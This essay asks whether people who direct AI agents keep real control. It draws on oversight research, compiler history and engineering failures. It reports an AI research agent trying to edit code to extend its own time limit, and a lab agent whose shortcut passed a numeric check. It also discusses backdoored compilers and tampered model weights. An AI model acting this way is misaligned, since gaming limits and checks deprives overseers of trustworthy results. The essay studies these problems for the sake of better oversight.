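# Will people who direct AI agents keep real control or become nominal supervisors?

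## What real control is, and what a nominal supervisor is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and then plans and carries out many steps itself, such as running commands or editing files. People direct agents in very different ways. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to move a company's customer records to a new database. The programmer reads the agent's plan, sees that the fourth step deletes the old records before anyone has checked the new ones, and sends the plan back. A colleague works with an agent that stops before each command and waits for permission. After answering ninety-nine of these requests by mid-afternoon, the colleague approves the hundredth, which looks much like the others.

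Once the programmer has accepted a corrected plan, the company's files hold the same kind of record for both people, a sign-off. A sign-off is a recorded human approval, whether or not the person examined what they approved. Only the programmer did the work of oversight, which is watching a system, judging what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Yet a manager or a customer may take either sign-off as assurance, meaning evidence that justifies confidence that a system is safe or aligned. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) retells a case of a small lapse in alignment from tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When experiments ran past the testers' time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

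Companies that sell agents often present the user as the safeguard against such behavior. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the system would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point. Whether users are in control depends on what they know, see and can do when the request arrives. A nominal supervisor is formally responsible for a system's output but lacks at least one of the four conditions for real control.

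### The four conditions of control

Passi and Singh wrote their primer for Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. They divide effective oversight into knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behavior and timely intervention when it fails. With some adjustment, their four components give a test that fits a machinist or a pilot as well as the user of an AI agent:

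1. Knowledge of the work and the tool: the person could recognize a bad result and has a realistic idea of how the tool fails.
2. Sight of what the tool does, including the steps between the request and the result.
3. Power to change the tool's work or refuse it.
4. Time to act before the damage is done.

The first condition is broader than the component it comes from, knowledge, which Passi and Singh define as an understanding of the system, its limits and its likely failures. The condition also covers skill in the work itself, because someone who knew everything about coding agents but nothing about databases would have approved the plan that deleted the records. Passi and Singh come close to including this skill when they advise employers to identify the expertise a reviewer needs. The third condition combines the limits a person sets before an agent starts with the corrections a person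 makes later, leaving time as a separate condition.

The conditions depend on one another. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists turn ordinary lab tasks into repeatable tests, run agents such as Claude Code and Codex on them, and then check the outputs and logs to see whether a scientist would accept the method. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The lab's rule is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. Because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed, the agent's final numbers fell within the permitted margin,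 and a reviewer who checked only those numbers would have passed the run. The team found the problem when they retraced the agent's steps.

Another test relied on knowledge of flies. The agent had to label each moment of a leg's movement as planted or swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, began with a plot of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. Someone who knows how flies walk can check this in a moment, but the check can miss subtler errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for the difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

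A complete record of what agents did may not help a supervisor follow their work, because it can be too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, received a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages while answering it, in a log of 7,230 words. Reading the whole log would take so much effort that a user would have little reason to delegate the question.

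The laboratory's members argued over how much of the method to write into the instructions. When the instructions were sparse, the agent filled the gaps with its own assumptions. Detailed instructions kept it closer to accepted practice, but Rachel, the project's supervisor, worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the scientists would have done the real thinking before the agent began. People who direct agents outside a laboratory face much the same choice, because specifying the work more closely means doing more of it themselves.

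This setting is favorable for oversight because the scientists are looking for the agents' mistakes, examine runs after they finish, and know roughly what the right answer should be. An ordinary user may have none of these advantages. A few cases from one laboratory are not enough to estimate how often oversight fails, but they show that even experts can miss a bad procedure if they check only whether the result looks correct.

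Passi and Singh also find that the builders of the agents they observed tend to give users ways to intervene, and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. The user who answers the prompt may then become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for failures that others shaped.

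### How attention and skill wear away

A person can meet all four conditions and still approve a bad result because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Good performance strengthens this bias. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent and its rare failures are harder to notice.

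Approval fatigue, by contrast, is a decline in attention caused by repeated requests for approval, and it can affect people who do not trust the machine at all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for users' response to permission prompts, in which an agent asks a person to approve one action before taking it. In another engineering article, Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93 percent of prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. By August 2026 the approval rate in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* was 97 percent. These rates do not prove inattention, because most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, as Anthropic concedes, and a careful reviewer might have approved nearly as many. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that takes over many of these approvals. To determine whether users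 were paying attention, one would need to know what share of harmful requests they stopped, which an approval rate does not reveal.

Deskilling is slower, and the word has two senses. A person can lose skill through lack of practice, or an occupation can require less skill once its skilled tasks are gone. Taxi drivers once needed to know local streets well, as the economist Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan. A veteran who follows a navigation screen for ten years may forget the streets, while a newcomer can take the job without ever learning them. Both kinds of deskilling weaken the first condition of control. A person who only approves an agent's work gets little practice in doing it, so overseeing the agent may erode the overseer's own skill.

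### Operators or signatures

People who direct agents could end up in one of two positions. In the first, they would operate powerful machines, much as a crane operator lifts loads that no crew could carry. They would decide what the machine is for, know it well enough to notice when something is wrong, and be able to stop it. They would use their skill to specify and judge the work instead of doing it, and that skill would matter more than before.

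People who direct AI agents may instead become nominal supervisors. The agent would plan the work, do it and write the explanation of it, and the person would approve it to satisfy a rule or a client. When something failed, the person would answer for it. Their job title and salary could be the same as those of someone with real control.

Harry Braverman made the best-known argument for expecting nominal supervision in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He held that managers use machines to separate planning from doing. He started from Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management" and who wanted to move "all possible brain work" out of the workshop and into a planning department. In Braverman's account, machinery carries the separation further because control passes from the worker to a device that management runs from outside, and office work and other mental labor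 are divided in the same way. He drew on James Bright, who had studied thirteen highly automated production systems in the 1950s and concluded that the operator of an automatic machine becomes "a sort of watchman". The main objection is that the workforce as a whole did not lose skill. *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* (Adler, 2004) reports that factory operatives and laborers fell from 26 to 12 percent of American workers between 1900 and 2000, while professional and technical workers rose from 4 to 16 percent. Studies with independent measures of skill almost all find a modest rise.

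The objection is strong against the claim that machines make workers in general less skilled. But according to Clark and Judt's *Revisiting Harry Braverman's Classic Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman thought that claim too simple and cared most about who controls the work, regardless of pay. *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis* (2015) mentions other critics, who complain that he underplayed workers' capacity to resist. If they are right, people can win or keep control, and machinery alone does not determine who has it.

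### What occupational history can show

Skill and control need separate measurement. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, distinguished the complexity of a job from the autonomy and control it allows, and blamed poor measures of both for some of the confusion about whether work was gaining or losing skill. The two can move in opposite directions, as they have in Britain. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, in *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, report on a national survey series that asks employees how much influence they have over which tasks they do, how they do them, how hard they work and to what standard. The share with a great deal of influence fell from 44 percent in 2012 to 34 percent in 2024. In 1992 it had been 62 percent, according to WISERD's *Who’s thriving, who’s struggling and who’s stuck at the kitchen table*. Meanwhile the share of workers whose jobs would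 now require a graduate-level qualification rose from 20 percent in 1986 to 46 percent in 2024, as Davies, Felstead and colleagues found in *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*

The survey also found something close to nominal participation. In 2024, 74 percent of employees said their managers held consultative meetings, but only 28 percent thought they could influence decisions affecting their work. However, the answers are self-reported, and the questions concern influence over tasks, not the power to overrule a machine. Much of the fall also came long before AI agents.

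Adler rejects autonomy as a yardstick altogether. He thinks using it reflects nostalgia for the independent craftsman and ignores the gains that come when people depend on one another in well-organized work. He may be right about the quality of jobs, but his argument does not help with assurance, because an outsider can learn nothing about a thing from the approval of somebody who had no power to refuse it.

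Employment and pay are much easier to trace than control, but they are poor substitutes for it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared the tasks of 303 American occupations across four decades of computerization. Where automation removed the expert tasks, pay tended to fall and employment to grow, because more people could do the remaining work. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million in 1980 to 1.48 million in 2018, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Accounting clerks, who lost mostly routine tasks, became fewer and better paid. Autor and Thompson measured expertise, not control, but the case of the inventory clerks shows that an occupation can nearly triple in size while its members lose the knowledge on which control depends.

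So the number of people in an occupation is weak evidence of whether they could still overrule their machines. Historians have to piece that together from training rules, accident investigations, union contracts and descriptions of particular workplaces, and the record is patchy. Programmers, drafters, typesetters, machinists, pilots and doctors have all worked with machines that took over part of a skilled job. Their experience can show which of the four conditions people kept, and whether law, training or bargaining helped them do so. It is a weaker guide to how an agent will change the work, because a numerically controlled lathe follows a procedure that people wrote beforehand. The user of an agent also hands over what Passi and Singh call discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow.

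## Programmers after compilers

A compiler is a program that translates what a programmer writes into instructions that a particular computer can carry out. Programmers handed this translation over to compilers in the late 1950s, and few now read the resulting instructions, but they still decide what their programs do. This is an encouraging precedent for people who direct AI agents, provided that agents resemble compilers in the ways that let programmers keep control.

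IBM's *General Information Manual FORTRAN* (1961) explains the translation with one line of FORTRAN, a language for mathematical work whose name is short for "formula translating". The line is D = A+X-Y. It tells the computer to add A and X, subtract Y and keep the result as D. In the numerical code of the manual's example, the same job takes four instructions:

| Operation code | Storage location | Effect |
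|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0679 | Add the number at location 0679 |
| 10 | 0680 | Add the number at location 0680 |
| 11 | 0681 | Subtract the number at location 0681 |
| 21 | 1027 | Store the result at location 1027 |

A programmer who writes the FORTRAN line instead of the four instructions needs to know only what should happen to the numbers, and doesn't have to remember that 10 means "add" or where in the machine each number is stored. Programmers call the line they write source code and the translated instructions machine code.

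### How FORTRAN won over its skeptics

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine code or in assembly language, which replaces numerical codes with short names but still requires the programmer to spell out the machine's steps. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, described these programmers as a "priesthood" who welcomed help with clerical drudgery but scorned the idea that a mechanical process could write an efficient program.

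Programmers had reasons to be skeptical of compilers. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that earlier "automatic programming" systems made computers run five or ten times slower. Promoters also claimed these systems had "almost human abilities" to understand what users needed, but customers who looked closer found them clumsy and full of exceptions.

Backus made a financial case to his managers. In 1954, a computer center spent at least as much on its programmers as on its computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging together could make up three quarters of the cost of running the center, and that share would grow as computers got cheaper.

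IBM's upcoming computer, the 704, made the task harder. Earlier machines had no circuits for arithmetic on decimal fractions and spent most of their time on it, which hid the waste in automatically produced programs. The 704 did this arithmetic about ten times faster, so the waste would be noticeable. Backus believed that customers might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. His team therefore treated the language as the easy part and put its effort into the compiler. In late 1954 and early 1955 the team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and its estimate stayed at six months until the release in April 1957, after some 18 person-years of work.

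One of the first copies of the compiler apparently reached a Westinghouse laboratory as an unlabeled deck of about 2,000 punched cards. The staff guessed what it was and fed it a test program. The compiler reported a missing comma. After the staff added it, the computer printed 28 pages of correct results with a few layout faults.

There was little published evidence on efficiency. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, by Backus, Beeber and colleagues, describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a sizable program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The programmer guessed that coding by hand might have taken three days and would not have made the program noticeably faster. The team chose this example, and they warn that such a case seldom gives a good measure of a system. Backus later said that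 compiled programs often ran faster than handwritten ones, but he too was judging a product he had helped develop.

Adoption is more persuasive evidence, because computer time was expensive and customers had good reason to drop a tool that wasted it. In April 1958, a year after the release, more than half of 26 surveyed sites with a 704 used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By that fall, it was producing over half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so 704s in use.

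### The coder who barely existed

Hardly anyone in this period held the separate job of coder, turning programmers' plans into machine instructions. Popular histories of computing often treat coders as a distinct, lower grade of worker that the compiler abolished while leaving the planners alone. At MIT's 1954 summer conference, 8 of more than 50 participants said, when asked, that their groups distinguished coders from programmers, and only Douglas Aircraft kept the two jobs strictly apart. UNIVAC, an early computer manufacturer, had planned such a division in 1949 but dropped it once its first machine was running. In 1959 the US Department of Labor listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing, and this kind of coder was not among them.

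The distinction between programmers and coders began on paper, in an early report by Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann. They separated planning from coding, probably because Goldstine knew how the US Army organized calculation by hand, with mathematicians drawing up worksheets for others to fill in. Grace Hopper, who ran UNIVAC's automatic programming department, made the coder well known. In 1954 she called coding "the first human operation to be replaced by the computer itself", while admitting that nobody had clearly separated coders from programmers. About 60 percent of the mentions of human coders in the trade magazines between 1954 and 1960 come from three articles that Hopper and her team published in 1955. They were selling automatic coding to a doubtful audience, which could more easily accept a machine that replaced a lowly coder than one that did part of a programmer's job.

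The absence of a separate coder matters a good deal for the question of control. The compiler took over one task from people who also did the planning, so those who stopped writing machine code still knew what the program was for. Braverman's separation of planning from doing did not happen here, because the same people kept the planning and some of the doing.

The sociologist Philip Kraft thought the separation was coming anyway. In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), he applied Braverman's argument to software. He argued that managers were using standardized methods to break the work into routine pieces for lower-paid, less skilled people. One such method was structured programming, which restricts a program to a few approved patterns.

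Employment since then does not look like that of a deskilled trade, although part of it fits Kraft. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, puts the number of computer programmers in the United States at 500,000 in 1995. For 2025 he gives 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers. He describes the programmer of 1995 as someone who translated fairly well-specified business needs into exact instructions for a machine and had little to do with the program once it was in use. The developer of 2025, in his account, chooses and combines ready-made components, keeps the resulting service running and is called when it fails. The occupation closest to pure translation has halved, while the one that involves more decisions now employs four and a half times as many people as programming did in 1995.

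These are round numbers, and some of the growth is probably relabeling. American statistics in 1995 counted systems analysts separately from programmers, and some of those analysts would now be called developers. DeLong also says he could find little good research on how the work had changed, so the contrast between the two jobs is largely his own. As with the inventory clerks, growth is weak evidence about control. The figures do rule out the simplest version of Kraft's forecast, in which better tools leave a shrinking core of planners and a mass of workers doing routine tasks.

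### Why programmers could stop reading machine code

Compiled code was hard to follow from the start. In the first fragments of code the FORTRAN compiler produced, Backus and his colleagues found jumps that matched no statement in the source and formulas that had been heavily rearranged. The same statement could produce no instructions in one program and many scattered ones in another. Often only the colleague who had written the relevant part of the compiler could explain the output. A programmer who read and approved every machine instruction would have learned little from doing so.

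Programmers did not need to see the machine's steps because source code has a defined meaning. Vando's *Nondeterminism's not the problem* gives the example of Java, whose 892-page official specification defines what each construct must do. If a correct Java program behaves differently, the Java tools have a bug that somebody can fix. A compiler may rearrange the machine code in any way that preserves the meaning of the source. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* points out that when a C or Python program does something unexpected, the programmer is much more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have found an error in the compiler or interpreter, so the source is the place to look.

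The first run of the 47-statement job gave wrong results. The programmer studied the output, traced the mistake to one FORTRAN statement, rewrote it and compiled the program again, without examining the machine's memory. For harder cases, Backus and colleagues advised adding statements that print intermediate values and comparing them with hand calculations.

IBM was responsible for errors in the compiler itself. Customers reported them by telegram, mail and telephone, and Backus's team found the causes and sent correction cards to every site. All the customers ran the same compiler, so when one found an error, the others got the correction too.

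Programmers who used FORTRAN therefore kept all four conditions of control, but at a higher level. They knew the problem and the language. They could see the source and the results, change the source, and test the program before anyone relied on it. The designers also planned for the compiler to print the machine code in a readable form that programmers could alter, so anyone who distrusted the translation could check it.

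Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, described a limit to programmers' trust in compilers in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice, so the attacker adds a second alteration, which recognizes when the compiler is compiling a new version of itself and inserts both alterations again. After compiling this version once, the attacker deletes both alterations from the source. Every later compiler built with the corrupted one still adds the secret password, but a programmer could read every line of source code without finding it.

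Ordinary compiler bugs are more common than sabotage. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning.

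One of those compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the source. Csmith found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. But by early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler for which Csmith could no longer find code that it compiled incorrectly, after about six years of processor time. Random programs test unusual cases that everyday programs avoid, so the 325 bugs do not mean that programmers were foolish to trust their compilers. The method depends on C having a definition, because without one nobody could rule out that two compilers that disagreed were both right.

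Some things that programmers care about fall outside the definition of the language. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of code whose running time must not vary. This matters in cryptography because an attacker who can time a calculation may be able to work out the secret key. Most languages have no way to state the requirement, so until recently, according to Trail of Bits, developers had to insert assembly language, the machine's own instructions, by hand.

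### Are coding agents the new compilers?

Many programmers now expect that people will rarely read or write source code, as already happened with machine code. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers older colleagues who checked the assembly code their tools produced until they trusted it enough to stop. Dash describes teams that write no code. They write a specification, which states what the software must do, and give the agents enough context and resources to produce the software. Then they test the result, and a named person is accountable for some of the tests. Rizvi-Martel (2026), in *Agentic Coding*, also compares today's distrust of agents with the distrust that greeted earlier layers of abstraction. The history of FORTRAN gives this comparison some support, since the skeptics of 1954 had sound evidence about the tools of their day but had lost the argument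 by 1958.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a language model, the kind of AI model that underlies these agents, wrote a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent. Claude Code turned the specification into a working program. Given the same specification and a one-line instruction to implement it, that program then wrote a second version of itself. Nobody edited the code, and a manual check found that both versions met the specification. Compiler writers have long treated a compiler that can compile itself as a milestone, and Monperrus sees the same milestone here. Monperrus recommends reviewing the specification, which an engineer can read in five minutes, and treating the code as disposable.

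Larger projects already work somewhat like this. Monperrus cites a team of three to seven engineers who used OpenAI's Codex to build a million-line program in five months without writing any of the code by hand. The team treated its structured documents, not the code, as the authoritative description of the system.

But two programs can both satisfy a 926-word English specification and still differ in ways that matter to someone. Monperrus in effect concedes this by offering a test for a good specification, which is to give it to two engineers or two models and see whether the resulting programs behave alike. An expression like A+X-Y doesn't need such a test, because the programming language defines what it means.

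Someone who asks in English for duplicate customers to be removed from a list can easily leave questions unsettled without noticing. Two records with the same name and address may belong to one customer or to a father and son. If they belong to one customer, the program must keep either the older record or the newer one. A programmer writing the code has to settle such questions, because the program will not work until some rule is in place.

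Dijkstra (1979), a Dutch computer scientist, made the classic version of this argument in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Since the first computers, people had complained that the machine obeyed instructions containing an obvious mistake, and had hoped for "more sensible machinery". Dijkstra thought they misunderstood what formal notation did for them. In his view, ordinary language seems natural because people can easily use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

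Dijkstra did not have to consider machines that are good at guessing what people mean. A capable colleague who hears the request about duplicates will fill most of the gaps sensibly, and many gaps do not matter. Current agents can often do the same, so his argument is now weaker as a prediction that programming in English would fail. It still holds as an argument about control, because the person who receives a program built on a good guess may never learn that there was a choice to make.

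The gaps also mean that the same request can yield different programs. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) describes this variation in code from language models in general, citing a 2023 study in which ChatGPT answered identical requests with code that varied in correctness, style and complexity. The paper therefore tests three separate solutions for each model and task. Newer agents vary too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 agent runs in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some variation remained even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

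Vando thinks that critics make too much of randomness, and he has a point. A compiler that picked at random between two equally correct sets of instructions would do no harm, and an agent that always answered a vague request the same way would still be guessing. Variation becomes a problem when the versions differ in something that matters to the user. Then a person who carefully reviews Monday's code learns little about the code an agent regenerates on Tuesday from the same specification.

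Agents also make design decisions that a compiler does not. A compiler chooses which register will hold a number. According to Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, coding agents select a program's frameworks, set up its infrastructure and connect it to other services, often within seconds, and almost nobody reviews these choices as design decisions. The choices can determine how hard the program will be to change years later. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) credits Konrad and colleagues with showing that the wording of a request alone can produce structurally different systems for the same task. It adds that the size of the effect depends on the structure of the program being changed.

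It is less clear whether agents' designs are worse than people's. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews research that points both ways. Over long series of changes, the structure of agents' code deteriorated faster than that of human code. When researchers added structural requirements to a task, the share of tests that agents passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points. But a study of Java projects found no change in the number of architectural warning signs after the projects adopted agents, and giving a model a written description of the intended architecture improved its code. The review also warns that passing tests is weak evidence that a change respects the design. That is a problem for Dash's proposal to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

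Thompson's attack has a counterpart in AI code generation. Monperrus points out that someone who tampered with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, could corrupt every program it writes without leaving a trace in the specification. Users cannot read the weights, and an outside company updates them.

It is possible to turn a language model into something very close to a compiler, at a price. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, built a language in which the programmer writes only formal specifications and a model writes the code. To specify a function that finds the largest number in a list, the programmer states that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. Before any code can run, the model must prove that the specification allows only one answer for each input:

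*If pre(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) all hold, then o₁ = o₂.*

Here pre(x) means that x is a permitted input, and q(x, o) means that the output o satisfies the specification for x. If the programmer forgot to say that the result must be in the list, both 7 and 1,000 would qualify for the list 3, 7, 5. The proof that only one output qualifies would then fail, and the compiler would reject the specification. The model must also prove that an answer always exists and that its code produces it. A conventional program called a verifier checks all the proofs, so even a model that attempted sabotage could not change what the function returns. Henniger and colleagues conclude that people almost never need to read the code.

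They acknowledge that the specification does not fix how fast the code runs, so a hostile model could make it run very slowly on certain inputs. They also acknowledge that an error in the verifier would leave the user unprotected from a model that nobody is supervising, and that the specification itself can be wrong. Once the specification has to be complete, they say, writing it is almost the same as writing a program.

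Keles, a programmer who has also asked whether an agent could be the next compiler, answers, "Specifying systems is hard; and we are lazy." Most people who use coding agents want to write far less than Djinnlang requires. They describe part of what they need, the agent decides the rest, and they find out what it decided by reading the code or using the program.

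## Engineers and drafters after computer-aided design

Engineers who design buildings and bridges also handed much of their routine work to computers, but American law still holds one of them responsible for the result. A state-licensed engineer has a personal seal and may put it only on work he or she prepared or directed. An engineer who misuses the seal can lose the license. If a legal duty can make people examine what they approve, the effect should be visible in this profession.

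Computer-aided design (CAD) is software for drawing and modeling things before they are built. Drafters were a separate occupation when CAD arrived, whereas the coders whom the compiler supposedly replaced hardly existed. Drafting is therefore a better example of what happens when a machine takes over the lower-paid part of a skilled job.

### Who drew and who checked

Before CAD, a design engineer worked out an idea and sketched it. Drafters, often several to one engineer, then turned the sketches into detailed drawings with pencil and paper. Atharifar, Yildiz and Knapp (2013), in *Survey of the Current Academic and Industrial Trends in Utilizing the CADD*, describe these as clearly separate jobs, with a different education for each.

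The finished drawing went to a checker, usually an experienced drafter, who worked through a print line by line. Suppose the drawing shows a plate 300 millimeters long with two holes, the first 80 millimeters from the left edge and the second 140 millimeters further on, with the right edge 100 millimeters beyond that. The distances add up to 320, so at least one number is wrong. Drafters also drew the front and side of a part separately, and a feature that appeared in only one view could reveal a mistake. Some firms still check drawings much this way. Bernhardt (2016), in *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, describes reviewers who highlight what they accept and mark disagreements in red, and recommends that whoever made the drawing resolve every comment.

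### From drawing boards to models

Early CAD systems were mostly electronic drawing boards. Drafters drew the same lines on a screen, where they could copy or correct them in seconds. Later systems let a designer build a three-dimensional model, from which the software produces the drawings. If the designer makes a plate longer, the software updates every view. Many of these programs can also calculate whether a part is strong enough. Atharifar and colleagues give the example of Creo Parametric, which lets one person at one computer carry out many stages of a design.

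Views that come from one model no longer contradict each other, which eliminates a whole class of errors but also removes a useful clue for checkers. If a hole is in the wrong place in the model, it is in the wrong place in every view, so comparing the views will not reveal the mistake.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers recalls that about 35 years earlier it regarded plain CAD as a "drafting enhancement". It worried more about software that also helped with the design, because engineers might use it as "a crutch or substitute for judgement". But it allowed engineers to seal documents produced with such software if they, or people under their direction, had prepared them.

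Meanwhile, firms gave engineers more of the drafting. One respondent to the survey by Atharifar and colleagues complained that engineers now spend much of their time on drawings and far less on engineering. Another described companies that fire "unnecessary" people and hand their tasks to whoever can do them. A third proposed sacking the engineer instead and training the drafter properly. About 55 percent of the teachers surveyed agreed that better software had left industry needing more designers than drafters. These are opinions and hand-picked comments, so they show the direction of the change but not its size.

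Employment figures are firmer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Drafters*, counts 180,200 drafting jobs in 2025. In earlier editions of the same handbook, the bureau put the number at roughly 300,000 in the mid-1990s and about 252,000 in 2008. Its definitions have changed, which makes the comparison rough, but around two in five of the jobs have gone in thirty years. The bureau expects the total to rise by 1 percent by 2035, against 3 percent for all occupations, with most kinds of drafter still losing ground:

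| Type of drafter | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural and civil | 104,100 | 109,500 | +5% |
| Mechanical | 42,100 | 39,600 | −6% |
| Electrical and electronics | 18,900 | 18,200 | −3% |
| All other | 15,200 | 14,100 | −7% |
| Total | 180,200 | 181,400 | +1% |

The bureau attributes the losses to CAD, which makes drafters more productive and lets engineers and architects do many of their tasks. The drafters who remain earn a median of $68,090, about a third more than the median for all workers.

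Merging the two jobs helps engineers keep control because those who draw the details have to look at them. But it also weakens control, because the office has lost people who used to handle every drawing and might have asked an awkward question about one.

### The argument over deskilling

Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace in Britain, gave the best-known warning about CAD in *Architect or Bee?* (1980). In his account, a draughtsman of the 1930s designed a component, drew it, calculated the stresses in it and chose the material. By Cooley's time, each of these tasks belonged to a different specialist. He expected CAD to continue this division of work and to make designers keep pace with the computer. Chris Baldry and Anne Connolly, who studied Scottish drawing offices for *Drawing the Line* (1986), also saw CAD as a threat to drafters' skill and control over their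 work.

In a 1989 article, Ian McLoughlin asked whether CAD meant the "Taylorisation" of drawing office work, after Frederick Taylor's program of moving the thinking out of the workshop, and concluded that it largely did not. Drafters still needed their old knowledge to use the new systems, and much depended on how managers organized access to them.

McLoughlin's answer fits the later history somewhat better, since the jobs that survived involve more than pushing buttons. But all of this work is about British offices in the early years of CAD, and mainly about the quality of drafters' jobs. A firm could give its drafters good jobs and still employ engineers who would not recognize a wrong answer from the computer.

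One engineer who answered the 2013 survey described how that might happen. To draw a bolted connection with CAD, the user picks the holes, bolts, nuts and washers from a library, which takes a minute at most. Drawing it by hand is slower, but this engineer thought it left a "better (and permanent) understanding" of how the parts fit together.

### The sinking of Sleipner A

The designers of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform, trusted a computer analysis that was badly wrong. The platform's base was a cluster of 24 tall, hollow concrete cells. Where three round cells met, there was a small triangular gap open to the sea. As the base sank deeper, the water in these gaps pressed harder on the cell walls, while the cells themselves were still partly empty.

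The designers calculated the forces by finite element analysis, in which the engineer divides a structure into many small pieces and a program works out how each piece pushes and pulls on its neighbors. The accuracy of the result depends on how the structure is divided. Around the gaps the pieces were too coarse and too distorted, so the program underestimated the shear force in the walls (the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next) by about 47 percent. The real force was therefore nearly 1.9 times what the designers had allowed for. They made matters worse by ending some of the reinforcing steel too early.

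On August 23, 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to test it before they added the deck. At a depth of about 65 meters, a wall failed. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up on the bottom. Nobody died, but the loss was roughly $700 million. A more careful analysis afterwards predicted that the wall would fail at 62 meters.

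The program had done what its users asked, and the numbers from a coarse model look as precise as those from a good one. Anyone who checked the steel against the computed forces would have started from the same mistake. A rough estimate made without the model could have exposed it, and an engineer can do one on paper in a few minutes. At a depth of 65 meters, seawater presses on every square meter with the weight of about 67 tonnes, and each end of a short stretch of wall has to resist around half of the load on that stretch.

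The company still employed engineers who could redesign the base largely by hand, using the slide-rule-era methods they had used on the first platforms of this kind. They did so because a new computer analysis would have taken too long. By the time the new computer results arrived, the engineers had finished the design and the builders had put up most of the structure.

### Responsible charge

American licensing law is meant to ensure that the engineer who signs the work has that kind of knowledge. Responsible charge is a licensed engineer's legal duty to direct and control the work that carries their seal. NSPE defines it as active engagement in the work "from conception to completion", and adds that only reviewing the finished drawings, without involvement in the design, does not meet the definition.

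North Carolina's rules are more detailed. The state's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, in its 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, forbids engineers to seal a document unless they were in responsible charge of it. Responsible charge means having full professional knowledge of the work, following it while it is in progress, being able to answer questions about the decisions in it, and having the authority to change or reject it. This definition includes knowledge, sight and power, three of the four conditions of control, almost word for word. It leaves out the fourth, time, and the board sets no limit on how much work one engineer may seal in a week.

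### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Three walkways hung from the roof above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. On July 17, 1981, during a dance, the fourth-floor walkway and the second-floor walkway beneath it fell onto the crowd, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The engineers had made mistakes in their drawings and conversations and had skipped necessary calculations. CAD did not cause the collapse, but the case matters here because a seal and several approvals did not prevent it.

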